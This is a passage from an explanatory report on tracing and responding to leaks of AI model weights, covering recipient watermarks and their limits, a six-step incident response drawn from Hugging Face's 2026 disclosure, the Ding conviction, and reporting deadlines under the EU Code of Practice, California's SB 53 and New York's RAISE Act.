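score = size of the mark × √(number of marked weights) ÷ typical size of later changes

The score averages zero for a recipient who had a different copy, and it rarely exceeds 3. Suppose, for illustration, that each mark is 1% of the size of a typical weight and that compressing the weights to 4 bits changes them by about 10% of that size. The recipient whose copy leaked then scores 1% × 1,000 ÷ 10%, or 100. If the developer accuses only recipients who score 6 or more, the chance of falsely matching any of 200 recipients is about one in five million.

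By this calculation, the mark easily survives compression, and it should survive ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights less than compression does. To push the score below 6 with random changes, a thief would have to alter the weights by more than their typical size, which would ruin the model. In practice, a mark has to withstand the kinds of changes seen with the Mistral copy, which was compressed and then converted to another format, and people were already expecting fine-tuned versions.

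The calculation assumes that the thief doesn't know where the marks are. Someone with an unmarked copy could find them by subtraction, so the developer should mark the copies its own staff use too. Recipients could also average their copies. Averaging two would cut each one's score from 100 to 50, and averaging 17 would cut it to just below 6. A better method might need fewer copies. A thief can also reorder a network's internal units without changing its answers, and the developer would then have to match them up again before comparing copies. Since real attacks may combine several of these changes, the developer should test the method on a marked copy that it has compressed, fine-tuned and reordered before relying on it.

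These marks are useful only if the developer has the suspicious file. If the developer can only query the model through someone else's interface, it needs marks in the model's behaviour. It can train each recipient's copy to give unusual answers to, say, 20 secret prompts. Suppose an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving each answer. Even if fine-tuning erases 14 of the 20 answers from a leaked copy, the chance that an unrelated model would give six or more of them is below one in a trillion. However, filters around the service may block the unusual prompts, and a distilled model will probably not have learned the answers.

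A mark shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. Someone may have stolen the copy from the recipient, or one employee may have acted alone, as happened at Mistral's customer. Mensch knew what kind of recipient was responsible, but he didn't say publicly whether he had learned this from the watermark. A recipient could also suspect the developer of inventing the match, so the developer can deposit a hash of each secret list with a third party before delivery. The developer also has to record a separate file hash for each marked copy, because marked copies won't match an auditor's fingerprint of the unmarked model.

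### The response, in order

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's response to a July break-in by AI agents. The intruders reached internal datasets and passwords, but the company found no tampering with its public models. The first steps of the response would be much the same after a theft of weights.

1. Stop further copying. Staff close the route the copy took, suspend the accounts involved and disconnect the affected machines, saving the logs before they rebuild anything. A 2 TB file can leave in under half an hour on a fast connection, so the person on duty needs authority to disconnect a service without calling a meeting. Hugging Face's intruders moved between systems over a weekend, and the company has since set its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.
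2. Replace keys. Hugging Face revoked the passwords and access tokens it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. A developer should also encrypt its remaining copies under new keys. If only an encrypted file has left, the developer should then destroy the old key before the thief can get it.
3. Establish which version left. The hash, the recipient marks and the register should show whether it was the finished model, an early checkpoint or a research variant without refusals. Investigators also need to know whether the thief has the key. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.
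4. Notify. The developer tells the authorities, the police and any partner whose systems may be affected. Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists and published its account within a week of detecting the intrusion.
5. Warn those exposed to misuse. If the model is good at hacking, software companies need to know which kinds of flaw it finds, so that they can repair those first. If it could help with biological weapons, the warning should go privately to governments and to companies that sell synthetic DNA. The developer shouldn't publicise where to download the file.
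6. Review other holders. Anyone who shares a supplier, a key or an administrator with the source of the leak may be next. The developer should pause new deliveries until it has checked them.

The third step can take weeks, so the fourth and fifth shouldn't wait for a complete answer. An early warning may prove unnecessary, but that does less harm than giving a thief several weeks' start.

Once a usable copy is out, several of these steps can protect only what remains:

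| Step | What it can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further copying | Protect newer versions and other models | Recover the copy |
| Replace keys | Protect the encrypted copies that remain | Lock the copy that left |
| Ask websites to remove the file | Make it harder for casual users to find | Reach torrents and private copies |
| Withdraw the hosted model | Very little | Stop anyone who has the weights |
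| Update the safeguards | Protect users of the hosted service | Change the leaked copy |
| Warn potential victims | Give them time to prepare | Prevent the attempts |

Withdrawing the hosted model could make matters worse, because defenders would lose access while the thief kept a copy. If the weights are public, the developer should lower the model's security value in its register, unless the version it still protects differs from the leaked one.

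Legal action works best against a named person or company. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He faced up to 15 years for each count of espionage and 10 for each count of theft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). His lawyer had argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. That argument failed, and it would be harder to make if the developer had restricted access to its weights.

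### Who has to be told, and when

The EU's Code of Practice has the clearest timetable for reporting a leak. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

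The Code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, weights or "associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. This definition covers an intruder who opens the file without copying it. It less clearly covers a leak like Mistral's, in which an employee of an authorised customer passed the file on. But the people who downloaded that file were unauthorised, so reporting such a leak is the safer course.

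The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, its part in the incident, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A signatory can state that it doesn't yet have some of this information, so it has no reason to delay the report until it has identified the exact version of the model. It then sends an update at least every four weeks. Its final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, analyzes the causes. An incident counts as resolved when the developer has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the remaining risks, which it can do even if the weights stay public.

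Later misuse can trigger a shorter deadline. If the stolen model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days. It is 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Meta, which said it would not sign the Code, has the same legal duty but must show in another way that it complies.

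California's SB 53 has a much narrower definition, under which unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours.

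If a state stole a model and quietly used it for research, the theft would therefore trigger the EU duty but not California's. Developers could close this gap themselves by following the EU's five-day limit everywhere. They would need their customers and cloud companies to report a suspected leak within hours, because a developer can't begin any of the six steps until it knows about the leak.
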